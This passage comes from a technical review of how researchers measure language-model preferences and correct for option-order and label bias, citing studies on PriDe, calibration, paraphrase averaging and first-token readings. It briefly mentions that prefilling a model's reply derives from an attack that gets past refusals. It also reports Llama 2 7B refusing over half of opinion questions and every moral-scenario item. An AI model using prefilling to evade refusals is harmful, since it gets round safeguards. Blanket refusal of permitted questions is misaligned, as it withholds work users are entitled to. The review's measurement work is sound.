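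Neither idea applies to preferences. If a new wording raises the library's share from 0.5 to 0.8, it may have revealed a preference or created one, and there is no answer key to show which. A researcher can still do a crude check by trying each wording on a pair with an obvious answer, such as whether to give the same library £1,000 or £10. This would catch a wording the model misreads, for instance as an instruction to sort the options, but not one that draws the model's attention more to children than to animals.

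### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

Jiang and colleagues averaged the log-probability of each answer over the wordings and rescaled the results, which gives the geometric mean from the previous section. This was more accurate than averaging plain probabilities. They attribute this to the logarithm, which penalises any answer that even one wording makes very unlikely. That is useful when only one word in a vocabulary of thousands is correct and each prompt can rule out some wrong ones.

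When measuring a preference, averaging log-odds can let one extreme wording outweigh the others. Suppose the model chooses the library with probability 0.7 in three wordings and 0.001 in a fourth. The plain mean is 0.53, but averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.25, so the two rules imply different preferences. Under the additive model, this cannot happen with option order because the bias cancels, but wording effects cancel only if they average to zero over the chosen wordings.

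The choice between the two rules depends on the estimand, as it does with option order. A researcher who averages log-odds over wordings should also check that the result doesn't depend on a single extreme one.

### Which errors more wordings reduce

Messing splits the variance of an average score into parts and works out which part each change in the design would shrink. For one question put to one model, with V wordings and R answers to each, his formula reduces to

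variance of the average = (wording variance) / V + (sampling variance) / (V × R)

Suppose a model chooses the library with probability 0.7 under half of all possible wordings and 0.3 under the rest. Each wording's probability is 0.2 away from the average of 0.5, so the wording variance is 0.04. A single answer to a given wording has a sampling variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The table shows four ways to use 100 calls to the model.

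| Design | Wording part | Sampling part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 answers | 0.0400 | 0.0021 | 0.205 |
| 2 wordings, 50 answers each | 0.0200 | 0.0021 | 0.149 |
| 10 wordings, 10 answers each | 0.0040 | 0.0021 | 0.078 |
| 100 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.050 |

The sampling part depends only on the total number of answers, so it is the same in every row. With one wording, even a million answers would leave the standard error at 0.2. The researcher might not notice this if she counted only the sampling part, which would give her a standard error of 0.046. She would then report a clear preference for the library or the shelter, depending on which wording she had picked.

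Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI replies is better. He had language models grade the replies instead. With one grader and one wording, 95% confidence intervals were about right for 100 comparisons. At 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of them contained the average over all his graders and wordings, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the answer from that one grader and wording.

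By this arithmetic, asking a hundred wordings once each gives the smallest standard error, but one answer per wording can't distinguish a model that answers at random from one that is certain on each wording but reverses its answer between wordings. Both produce about fifty answers each way. Telling them apart takes at least two answers per wording, because the random model will repeat its answer half the time and the certain model every time. If the first-token probabilities are available, one call per wording is enough and there is no sampling error, so ten wordings need only ten calls for a standard error of 0.063.

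Whether variance across wordings counts as error depends on the estimand. Messing treats his wordings as a sample from all the wordings he might have used. If the estimand is instead the average over six particular wordings, and the researcher asks all six, the choice of wording adds no error, but the result applies only to those six.

Adding wordings doesn't reduce other errors. Error from differences between models or temperatures shrinks only if the researcher also averages over several models or temperatures. Otherwise, Messing recommends publishing the results for each one separately. An error that every wording shares, such as a bias from forcing the model to choose, doesn't shrink at all. The calculation also can't show that the question measures a value, which Messing notes takes outside evidence.

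In his own tests, the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on a safety benchmark, while the choice of grading model contributed 43.8%. These figures are weaker evidence that wording matters little for preferences, because they are averages over many questions. A wording that favours one answer on some questions and the opposite answer on others has little effect on a benchmark total, but its full effect remains when the researcher is asking only about the library and the shelter.

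### Several estimates from one wording

Asking the model for several estimates in one reply is an alternative to paraphrasing that takes fewer requests. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this method on judgment biases, such as the effect of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. The model received one wording and returned five estimates, each with a weight, and Jhang took the weighted average. In one example, the estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and their weighted average was 1.925%, while a separate request for a single estimate produced 2%.

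Generating five estimates in sequence from one wording is not paraphrase pooling, because any effect of that wording remains in all five. The estimates also depend on each other, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance across five model configurations, some of the biases themselves and others of the effect of the five-estimate format. Eleven showed an effect in a definite direction, but only one effect was reliably larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was a deterioration. After learning that an outcome had happened, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b should have given it a probability of 100%. It fell short, and the five-estimate format increased the shortfall by about 10 points. The same format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's shortfall by about 4 points.

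In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points, while applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed it by only 0.05. The request itself had changed the answers, so adding it to a values question introduces another wording to test.

### What a model would pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured how much paraphrasing matters for preferences with no right answer. They gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They then fitted a score for each room that adds up a coefficient for each feature. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay, the extra cost in Hong Kong dollars that would cancel out the feature's benefit.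 They ran every choice at temperature 0 and in both option orders.

Order alone changed some of the estimates substantially. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated willingness to pay for a harbour view instead of a city view was HK$511 in one order and HK$193 in the other. GPT-4o's went from HK$116 to HK$365, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only went from HK$264 to HK$241.

The researchers then reworded the prompt in three ways and tested both orders again. The estimates from Gemini stayed close together, those from GPT-4o varied more, and those from Llama varied most. Some of Llama's were negative, which would mean paying to avoid a better feature. An average over the paraphrases would describe Gemini well, but for Llama it would combine positive and negative estimates of the same feature's value.

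Some of Llama's spread comes from sources other than the wording. Its estimates also moved the most when Reusens and colleagues repeated the runs at temperature 0.7, and some fell outside the range of the paraphrased results with a new set of 240 choices. The three models are also a favourable selection, because the researchers dropped four smaller ones whose choices fitted the scoring model badly, followed the option order (Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room) or implied a liking for higher prices.

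Changing the length of a description had a larger effect than rephrasing it. Removing breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club cut the price the models would pay for access by about half. A longer description of the harbour, with famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. The club result is partly reasonable, since a guest would pay less for a club without breakfast. The harbour result is harder to classify. The longer description adds detail about the same view, so a researcher has to decide whether it is a new wording of the question or describes a different room.

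## Tests on questions with known answers: dividing out label priors against averaging

Researchers test corrections on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science questions) because the right answers are known, whereas nobody can check how much GPT-4o values a harbour view. If a correction removes a distortion, the model should be right more often, and its score should depend less on which letter labels the right answer.

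Without a correction, a model's score can depend heavily on which letter the right answer has. Zheng and colleagues moved the right answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. The open model LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than LLaMA 30B on the original questions, but when the answer was always A it scored 65.3%, lower than LLaMA 30B.

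They measure this effect with a statistic called RStd. For each letter, they compute the model's accuracy on the questions whose right answer carries that letter, and RStd is the standard deviation of those accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points. It was 6.1 when they told the model that the options were in random order, and 4.5 when they asked it to think step by step. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, but removing the letters lowered accuracy in most of the 20 models they tested. They therefore looked for a correction that keeps the letters.

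### Asking an empty question

One way to measure a model's lean towards a label is to replace the text it should label with a meaningless input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. Their ordinary prompts showed a few film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", then a new review for the model to mark. GPT-3 leaned towards labels that were frequent among the examples, close to the end of the prompt, or common in its training text. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it marked nearly 90% of new reviews "Negative".

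They then put "N/A" where the new review should be. An unbiased model would split evenly, but in one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and rescales:

corrected P(label) ∝ P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing by the empty-input probabilities gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, which rescale to 0.48 and 0.52, so the answer changes to "Negative". On the log-odds scale, this subtracts the model's lean on the empty input. It works only if the bias shifts every answer by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt where this was nearly true, since moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%.

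"Calibrate Before Use" measures a model's bias toward each label by giving it three inputs with no content, one of them an empty string, and averaging the label probabilities. It then divides that bias out of the model's answers. In the paper's tests, this correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made results vary less between prompts. It needs no labeled data and only a few extra queries. According to the paper, the bias depends on the whole prompt, so a researcher who changes the examples or the layout has to measure it again.

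An input that looks empty to a person can still carry content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model judging whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", the model leans towards yes, apparently because the two texts match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words drawn from the task's own texts and averages over several draws. According to *Batch Calibration*, this method also fails on the same task.

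The library question has the same weakness. A researcher could ask whether the model prefers "N/A" or "N/A", and because the options are identical, any lean towards "A" would come from the layout. But the model may lean differently when it compares two real outcomes.

### PriDe: estimating the prior from real questions

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", avoids the empty input. It rests on the assumption by Zheng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that a letter part and a content part multiply:

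P(letter d in order k) = (1/Z) × prior(d) × content(the option that carries d in order k)

Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The formula assumes that neither the content part nor the prior depends on the order of the options. Because "A" is always listed first, the prior combines label bias and position bias, and PriDe removes them together.

PriDe takes a small random sample of the questions, about 5%, and asks each one in every rotation. For each sampled question, it averages each letter's log-probabilities over the rotations to estimate that letter's prior. Unlike the earlier geometric mean, which follows each option across the letters, this average follows each letter across the options, so the content parts cancel instead of the position parts. PriDe then averages the priors over the sampled questions, asks each remaining question in only one order, and divides its letter probabilities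 by the average priors.

Here is an example with two options, a model whose prior is 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and a sampled question on which the content alone would give the right answer 0.7:

| | "A" | "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer at A | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Right answer at B | 0.391 | 0.609 |
| Geometric mean of each column, rescaled | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The last row recovers the prior without using the answer key. Suppose the model then assigns a probability of 0.55 to "A" and 0.45 to "B" on a new question. Dividing by the prior gives 0.92 and 1.13, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55, so the corrected answer is "B".

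For 1,000 questions with four options, PriDe takes 1,150 queries if it rotates the options in a 5% sample (200 queries) and asks the rest once (950). Rotating every question takes 4,000, and using all 24 orders takes 24,000. At low budgets, PriDe reduced RStd and raised accuracy more than averaging over orders did, because averaging could correct only some of the questions. The estimated prior was about the same whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior estimated in one subject area usually worked in another, but accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different, for example when a prior from humanities questions was used to correct answers to ARC-Challenge.

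Dividing by one average prior assumes that the model's lean toward each label is the same on every question. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, typically to the model's second choice. If the formula were exactly right and every question had the same prior, the corrected answer would never depend on the option order, so reordering the options tests these two assumptions together.

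### Two ways to reach the same imbalance

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Hyunjong Ok, Minjae Park and Jaeho Lee tested 41 open models from seven families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question once per rotation of the options and took the letter with the highest first-token probability as the answer. One question asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, correctly chose "A". It chose "A" again after each rotation, when "A" meant electrical, then solar, then light.

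The radiator question flips, because the chosen content changes with the order. Now consider a question on which the model picks the same content in all four rotations. Its four answers fall once on each letter, so it adds nothing to any imbalance between letters. Let F be the flip rate, u the even share of 1/4 per letter, f the share of all answers on each letter, and g the same shares among the flipping questions only. Then

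f = (1 − F) · u + F · g

Subtracting u from both sides leaves f − u = F · (g − u). Taking the standard deviation across letters gives

SD(f) = F × SD(g)

The left side is the pooled letter imbalance, and SD(g) is the positional skew, a measure of how unevenly the flipping questions' answers fall on the letters. Two invented models show why the factors need separate figures:

| | Model X | Model Y |
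|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of "A" among answers to flipping questions | 42% | 94% |
| Positional skew | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Share of "A" among all answers | 32% | 32% |
| Pooled letter imbalance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two models have equal totals but different biases. Model X changes its answer on four questions in ten, with a mild lean towards "A". Model Y changes its answer on only one in ten, nearly always because it answers "A" whichever option has that label. Two real models, Qwen2.5-72B on everyday physics questions and Llama-3.2-3B on logic questions, also had almost the same imbalance, from opposite combinations of how often they changed their answers and how strongly they leaned towards one label.

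The equation follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the flips, as long as each option appears in each position equally often. When the researchers used random sets of four orders instead, the two sides of the equation typically differed by about a sixth.

Rotation also misses some flips. For models tested on all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 0.47, compared with 0.38 over the four rotations. About one in ten questions that looked stable under rotation flipped under another balanced set of four orders.

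### What flips and skew respond to

Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Some of this is unavoidable because a question that flips has at least one wrong answer, so a model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the relation also held among models whose accuracy was too low for this limit to matter. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities, even among questions it got wrong in every order.

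The positional skew had a much weaker relation to accuracy. It followed the letter prior instead, with answers that flipped leaning towards the letters that PriDe's prior favoured. To check this, the researchers divided out the same prior with its letters scrambled, and the skew rose instead of falling.

Recent closed models can answer the same prompt differently on different calls, which complicates measuring the effect of option order. The researchers asked three OpenAI models a set of MMLU questions under all four rotations of the options and then repeated one of the orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer 1.7% of the time when the question was repeated unchanged and 1.6% of the time when the options were reordered. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often after a reordering, 21.0% of the time against 16.8% for an unchanged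 repeat. A researcher who measures the flip rate of a closed model without repeating the same order will attribute some of the chance variation to option order.

### Correcting the lean or correcting the flips

The researchers compared dividing out a prior with a form of averaging they call the reversal product, which applies the product rule described earlier to an order and its reversal. They also tested a simple variant of the method in *Batch Calibration*, which uses each letter's average probability over a sample of real questions as the prior. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. The first two columns show typical ratios to the uncorrected value, converted from the study's average log changes. The letter gap is the accuracy when the right answer has the best letter minus the accuracy when it has the worst, in percentage points.

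| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Letter gap | Model pairs whose ranking depends on order | Change in accuracy | Change in stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 1.00 | 0.68 | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Average-letter prior | 0.97 | 0.61 | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 0.58 | 0.76 | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
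| PriDe, then reversal product | 0.58 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Average-letter prior, then reversal product | 0.57 | 0.54 | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

Dividing out a prior reduces the skew but barely changes the flip rate. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but 2.7% started. PriDe's formula implies that no flips should remain after the correction, so a single shared prior cannot explain most of them. The researchers did not separate the possible causes, which include errors in the estimated prior and biases that vary by question.

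The reversal product mainly reduces the flip rate, and it removes only part of the skew. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels, but a preference for the two outer letters survives, because reversal only swaps A with D and B with C. The researchers confirmed this by adding letter preferences of known shapes to the models' scores on MMLU. Adding a steadily declining preference did not change the reversal product's answers, but an added preference for the outer letters kept almost all of its effect. PriDe largely removed preferences of every shape they tried.

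Applying a prior correction before the reversal product lowers both factors and narrows the letter gap more than either method does alone. RStd alone would not have shown the difference between the methods, because when computed over the rotations it fell by the same amount, from 0.064 to 0.036, under both PriDe and the reversal product.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a similar split when they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions. Its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers stopped leaning towards particular letters, yet more than half still depended on the order of the options.

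### Stable and wrong

The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation. This share rose by 6.2 points under the reversal product, more than twice the gain in accuracy. With the correction, the model's answer stopped changing between rotations on 15.9% of questions, and about two in five of these stable answers were wrong.

Averaging rarely introduced these errors, since in nine out of ten cases the model had already chosen the same wrong option most often across the rotations and their reversals. About two in five of the newly stable wrong answers came from questions that the model had got wrong in every rotation, but with different wrong options. Averaging removes the changes in answer that were a sign the model was unsure, so these questions look the same as ones it answers confidently.

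A procedure can have a flip rate of zero but greatly reduce accuracy. Hanna and Feng had models write a free answer without seeing the options, then used a text-similarity program to match it to an option. The order of the options can't affect such an answer, but accuracy was much lower than when the question was asked directly. Matching with another language model worked better. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, the flip rate fell by 7.6 points from 20.3%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

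They also had models score each option alone from 0 to 100, which is appealing for value questions because the model never sees a list. Llama gave mostly round scores, so for 21% of MMLU questions, whether its answer counted as right depended on how ties were treated. The method also cannot handle an option such as "all of the above", which makes sense only beside the others. A preference between two outcomes is also a comparison, so scoring them separately may measure something else.

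### More orders or more precise weights

Averaging over four orders takes four times as much compute as asking once. A researcher who runs a model on her own computer could use that compute for numerical precision instead. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and storing each one in fewer bits saves memory and speeds up each query but rounds the numbers more coarsely. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared the two uses of compute on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, two very small open models, with 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. They measured compute as the bytes of weights read per question, with one query at 16 bits as the unit.

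| Setting | Cost | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |

Rounding to 6 bits did not reduce accuracy, so the saved compute was better used for extra orders. Rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy so much that averaging over four orders only matched one query at full precision. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, and averaging could not help because no content signal was left. Khan and colleagues recommend 6-bit weights and as many orders as the available compute allows, up to four. Their measure of compute ignores that all the orders can be processed together, which greatly reduces the compute each extra order needs. They also used the simplest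 rounding method and only two models, so the exact crossover may differ for other methods and models.

One of their questions is a case where averaging works especially well. It asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right answer was flashlights and extra batteries. The smaller model at 4 bits answered "A" in all four rotations, so counting its answers gives a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities across the rotations gave the flashlights 0.38 and the next option 0.24, so the model did favor the right answer, but its habit of choosing "A" had hidden this.

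Averaging also made the smaller model's confidence more accurate. At 16 bits, with a single option order, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.68 but was right only 49% of the time. After averaging over four orders, the probability fell to 0.58 and accuracy rose to 55%. So in this case the flattening that Zheng and colleagues noticed was partly a correction of overconfidence.

### What transfers to value questions

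The corrections, the flip rate and the positional skew don't need an answer key, so a researcher can use them all on value questions. Suppose she asks a model about 200 pairs like the library and the shelter, in both orders. It flips on 60 pairs, and on 50 of those it answers "A" twice. The flip rate is 0.30, and "A" makes up 83% of the answers to flipping pairs, so the skew is 0.33. Across all 400 answers, 60% are "A", so the pooled imbalance is 0.10. The order therefore decides the answer for three pairs in ten, usually because the model favors the letter "A".

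She has to calculate the flip rate before she averages, because averaging both orders of a pair always brings it to zero. PriDe does not always bring it to zero, so the flip rate after PriDe is a fair test of whether one letter prior fits all of her questions.

If she then averages the probabilities, each of the 60 flipping pairs will lean one way unless the two sides are exactly equal. On exam questions, averaging picked the right option in about three in five of the flips it resolved, which is some reason to think that averages carry information about content. But researchers could calculate that figure only because they had an answer key. Without one, she can't tell which leans reflect a preference and which come from leftover noise or bias.

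Flips also cluster where the two leading options are close. On an exam, one of two close options is still right, and a method that picks the slightly stronger one will usually gain accuracy. But a model may be nearly indifferent between the library and the shelter, and a procedure that reports a stable winner would then be reporting a preference the model doesn't have.

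## Reading answer probabilities or written answers

Dividing out a label prior and averaging log-odds both start from the probability that the model gives each letter. A researcher can read those probabilities directly or estimate them from written answers, and the two methods sometimes give different results for the same question.

### Why researchers read the first token

One query returns the model's probabilities for all the letters at once, with no sampling error. If the researcher counts answers instead, the share that chooses the library has a standard error of

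√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true probability and n the number of answers. For an evenly split model and ten answers, this is 0.16. Cutting it to 0.01 takes 2,500 answers.

Counting answers also gives little information about strong preferences. A model that chooses the library with probability 0.99 will usually choose it ten times in a row, but a model with probability 0.80 will do so about one time in ten.

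Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used the direct method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) to ask 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey. Their prompt listed the options by letter and ended with "Answer:", which made a letter the natural next token. They kept only the letters' probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one.

Answers that aren't single letters need more care. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues add up all the tokens that could begin the same option, such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. Two options can also begin with the same token. On a scale from 1 to 10, a first token of "1" might be the whole answer or the start of "10", so *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, also counts the probability that the answer ends after the "1".

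Some interfaces show probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so an answer letter may be missing from the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see five tokens for OpenAI's models. They gave a missing letter the lowest listed probability or the total probability of all unlisted tokens, whichever was smaller. Suppose "A" has 0.900, the other four listed tokens have 0.050, 0.030, 0.010 and 0.004, and "B" is missing. The unlisted tokens total 0.006, so "B" gets 0.004.

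This is the highest value "B" could have. If its true probability is 0.0001, the plain mean hardly changes, but the rule gives log-odds of 5.4 for "A" instead of 9.1. Averaging with the log-odds from the other order halves this error, so the estimate of D is too low by about 1.8.

### What rescaling hides

If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and "B" 0.02, rescaling them to sum to 1 produces 0.75 and 0.25. A model that gave "A" 0.75 and "B" 0.25 to begin with would get the same result. The first model's other 0.92 might be on "I", which could begin a refusal or "I would choose the shelter", on "Sure", or on "The", as in "The library". Rescaling therefore discards refusals along with other phrasings of the same answers.

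The discarded share can be large. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* asked models to pick a number. Among the instruction-tuned models and prompts it kept for analysis, the probability of answering with only a valid number ranged from 0.211 to almost 1. In some excluded cases, it was 0.002 or less.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a rescaled score can mislead. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths, but rescaling them still produced a normal-looking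 forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating readers who answered correctly from readers who didn't, with an AUC of 0.49 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. A values question that quotes a conversation or another questionnaire could fail in the same way.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, the total probability on the first tokens of the permitted answers, and treating a median below one half as a warning. But rescaled probabilities can still be informative when the option mass is low. The researchers also tested a routine that asks a model whether its own answer to a trivia question is true. "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet the rescaled probabilities separated right answers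 from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. The researchers could check this only because trivia questions, unlike preference questions, have known correct answers.

A high option mass can mislead too, because "A" is also an English word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". Reading only the first token would record this answer as option A.

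### The comparisons from 2024

Two studies led by Xinpeng Wang compared first tokens with the answers models went on to write. The models are now old, but the method is still standard. In the first, *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys to six open chat models. They asked each question in ten random option orders and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply.

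On the opinion questions, Llama 2 7B's first token and written answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time, depending on the instructions. For the 70B version, the rate was as low as 13.3%. Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions, so reading the first token would attribute opinions to it on many issues where a user would see a refusal. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject.

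The MMLU figures below come from the first study, except those for Gemma, which come from the second. In both studies, the models were told to give only a single letter.

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
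| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Llama 2 7B's first token and written answer disagreed on 51.4% of exam questions, which coincidentally matches its refusal rate on opinion questions. In the second study, its written answers were 43.1% accurate. Where the two readings disagreed often, the first token made the model look worse than it was.

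The second study, *Look at the Text* (2024), compared how much first-token and written answers depend on option order. It shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they vary more. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.52 for both. In the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed more than half the time, the written answers also showed less letter bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

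Part of the problem was that the researchers read the probabilities at the start of the reply, where the letter often wasn't. Llama 2 began every reply with a space token, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading the probabilities at the letter's actual position helped only slightly. Written answers were therefore the better choice for these models, though they still depended on the option order (entropy of 0.68 bits).

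### Newer models and the fixed opening

Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. They began each reply with a fixed phrase, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and read the next token. Average accuracy rose for every model, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead raised that score to 70.2%, so most of the gain came from getting the model to start with a letter.

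The phrase can also change the answer. It lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a benchmark of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the technique from an attack that gets past a model's refusals by writing the first words of its reply. A fixed opening may therefore make a model answer an opinion question it would otherwise have declined.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open model configurations, including Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. The models had to predict how particular people would answer political questions, so the study says more about the readings than about the models' own views. The researchers listed the options with letters or in full, and in the usual or reversed order, then measured how well each model's answers agreed across the four versions. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement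 and 0 is what chance would produce. For the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the results were:

| Reading | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| Token probabilities after a fixed opening phrase | 0.32 |
| Software allows only the listed options as a written answer | 0.74 |
| Model answers freely, then classifies its own reply | 0.76 |

Written answers have therefore kept their advantage in newer and larger models, and a fixed opening recovers little of it here. These studies all needed token probabilities, so their results don't cover closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

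### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model doesn't begin its response with its choice, and the opening token can reveal little about the answer. In tests on school maths problems in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave one opening token a probability of 0.995. When forced to start with a much less likely token, it was right about as often.

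Ahnert and colleagues instead read the first token after the reasoning ends. But that probability depends on the reasoning the model has just written. If r stands for one possible reasoning text, the probability that the model finally chooses the library, listed as "A", is

P(library) = Σᵣ P(r) · P("A" | r)

When a model reasons before answering, the researcher can read P("A" | r), the probability of "A" after one reasoning text r. This value will be close to 1 if the text concludes that the library is better and close to 0 if it concludes that the shelter is better, so each reading gives little more information than one sampled answer. The researcher therefore has to average over many reasoning texts. With ten texts from an evenly split model, her standard error is about 0.16, roughly the same as with ten sampled answers.

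Reasoning can also change the choice. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats the difference between the values a model expresses with and without reasoning as a separate quantity to measure. Comparing the two modes fairly is harder than switching reasoning on and off, because the wording of the prompt may change too. For example, Ajayi and colleagues asked for only "A" or "B" when testing without reasoning, but when testing with it they told the model to take its time and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B".

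Nor does reasoning reliably remove position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated the bias of four models on economic choices, where zero means no bias:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The bias grew in all four models, and in Qwen it also changed direction. Hanna and Feng found the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where reasoning nearly removed its bias towards particular letters. The difference may be that an exam question has a correct answer the model can reach by reasoning. On a preference question, the model may write a justification for whichever option it already favoured.

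### Counting answers when the probabilities are hidden

When a provider hides token probabilities, the simplest substitute is to sample answers repeatedly, but the model often gives the same answer every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it to answer survey questions as those people would. For 57% of the person-question pairs, all 50 calls returned the same answer.

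The same thing happened when they asked GPT-4o to choose "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with 0.3. It chose "A" in all 200 calls. In some of their tests the log-odds of the favoured answer were above 14, meaning odds of more than a million to one. Turning such odds into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

Sampling still works here as an estimate of the model's probabilities. If a model gives the library answer a probability of 0.9999, ten library answers out of ten are the expected result, though they don't show how strong the preference is.

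### Asking the model to state a distribution

A model can instead write down its probabilities, such as 70% for the library and 30% for the shelter. In October 2026, Huang, Diggans and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), used this method to study which of 300 American airports a traveller would fly to. They ruled out reading token probabilities, since an airport code can take several tokens and a single distribution would need 300 to 900 passes through the model. They then compared the two remaining methods on Llama 3.3 70B, for travellers leaving Indianapolis:

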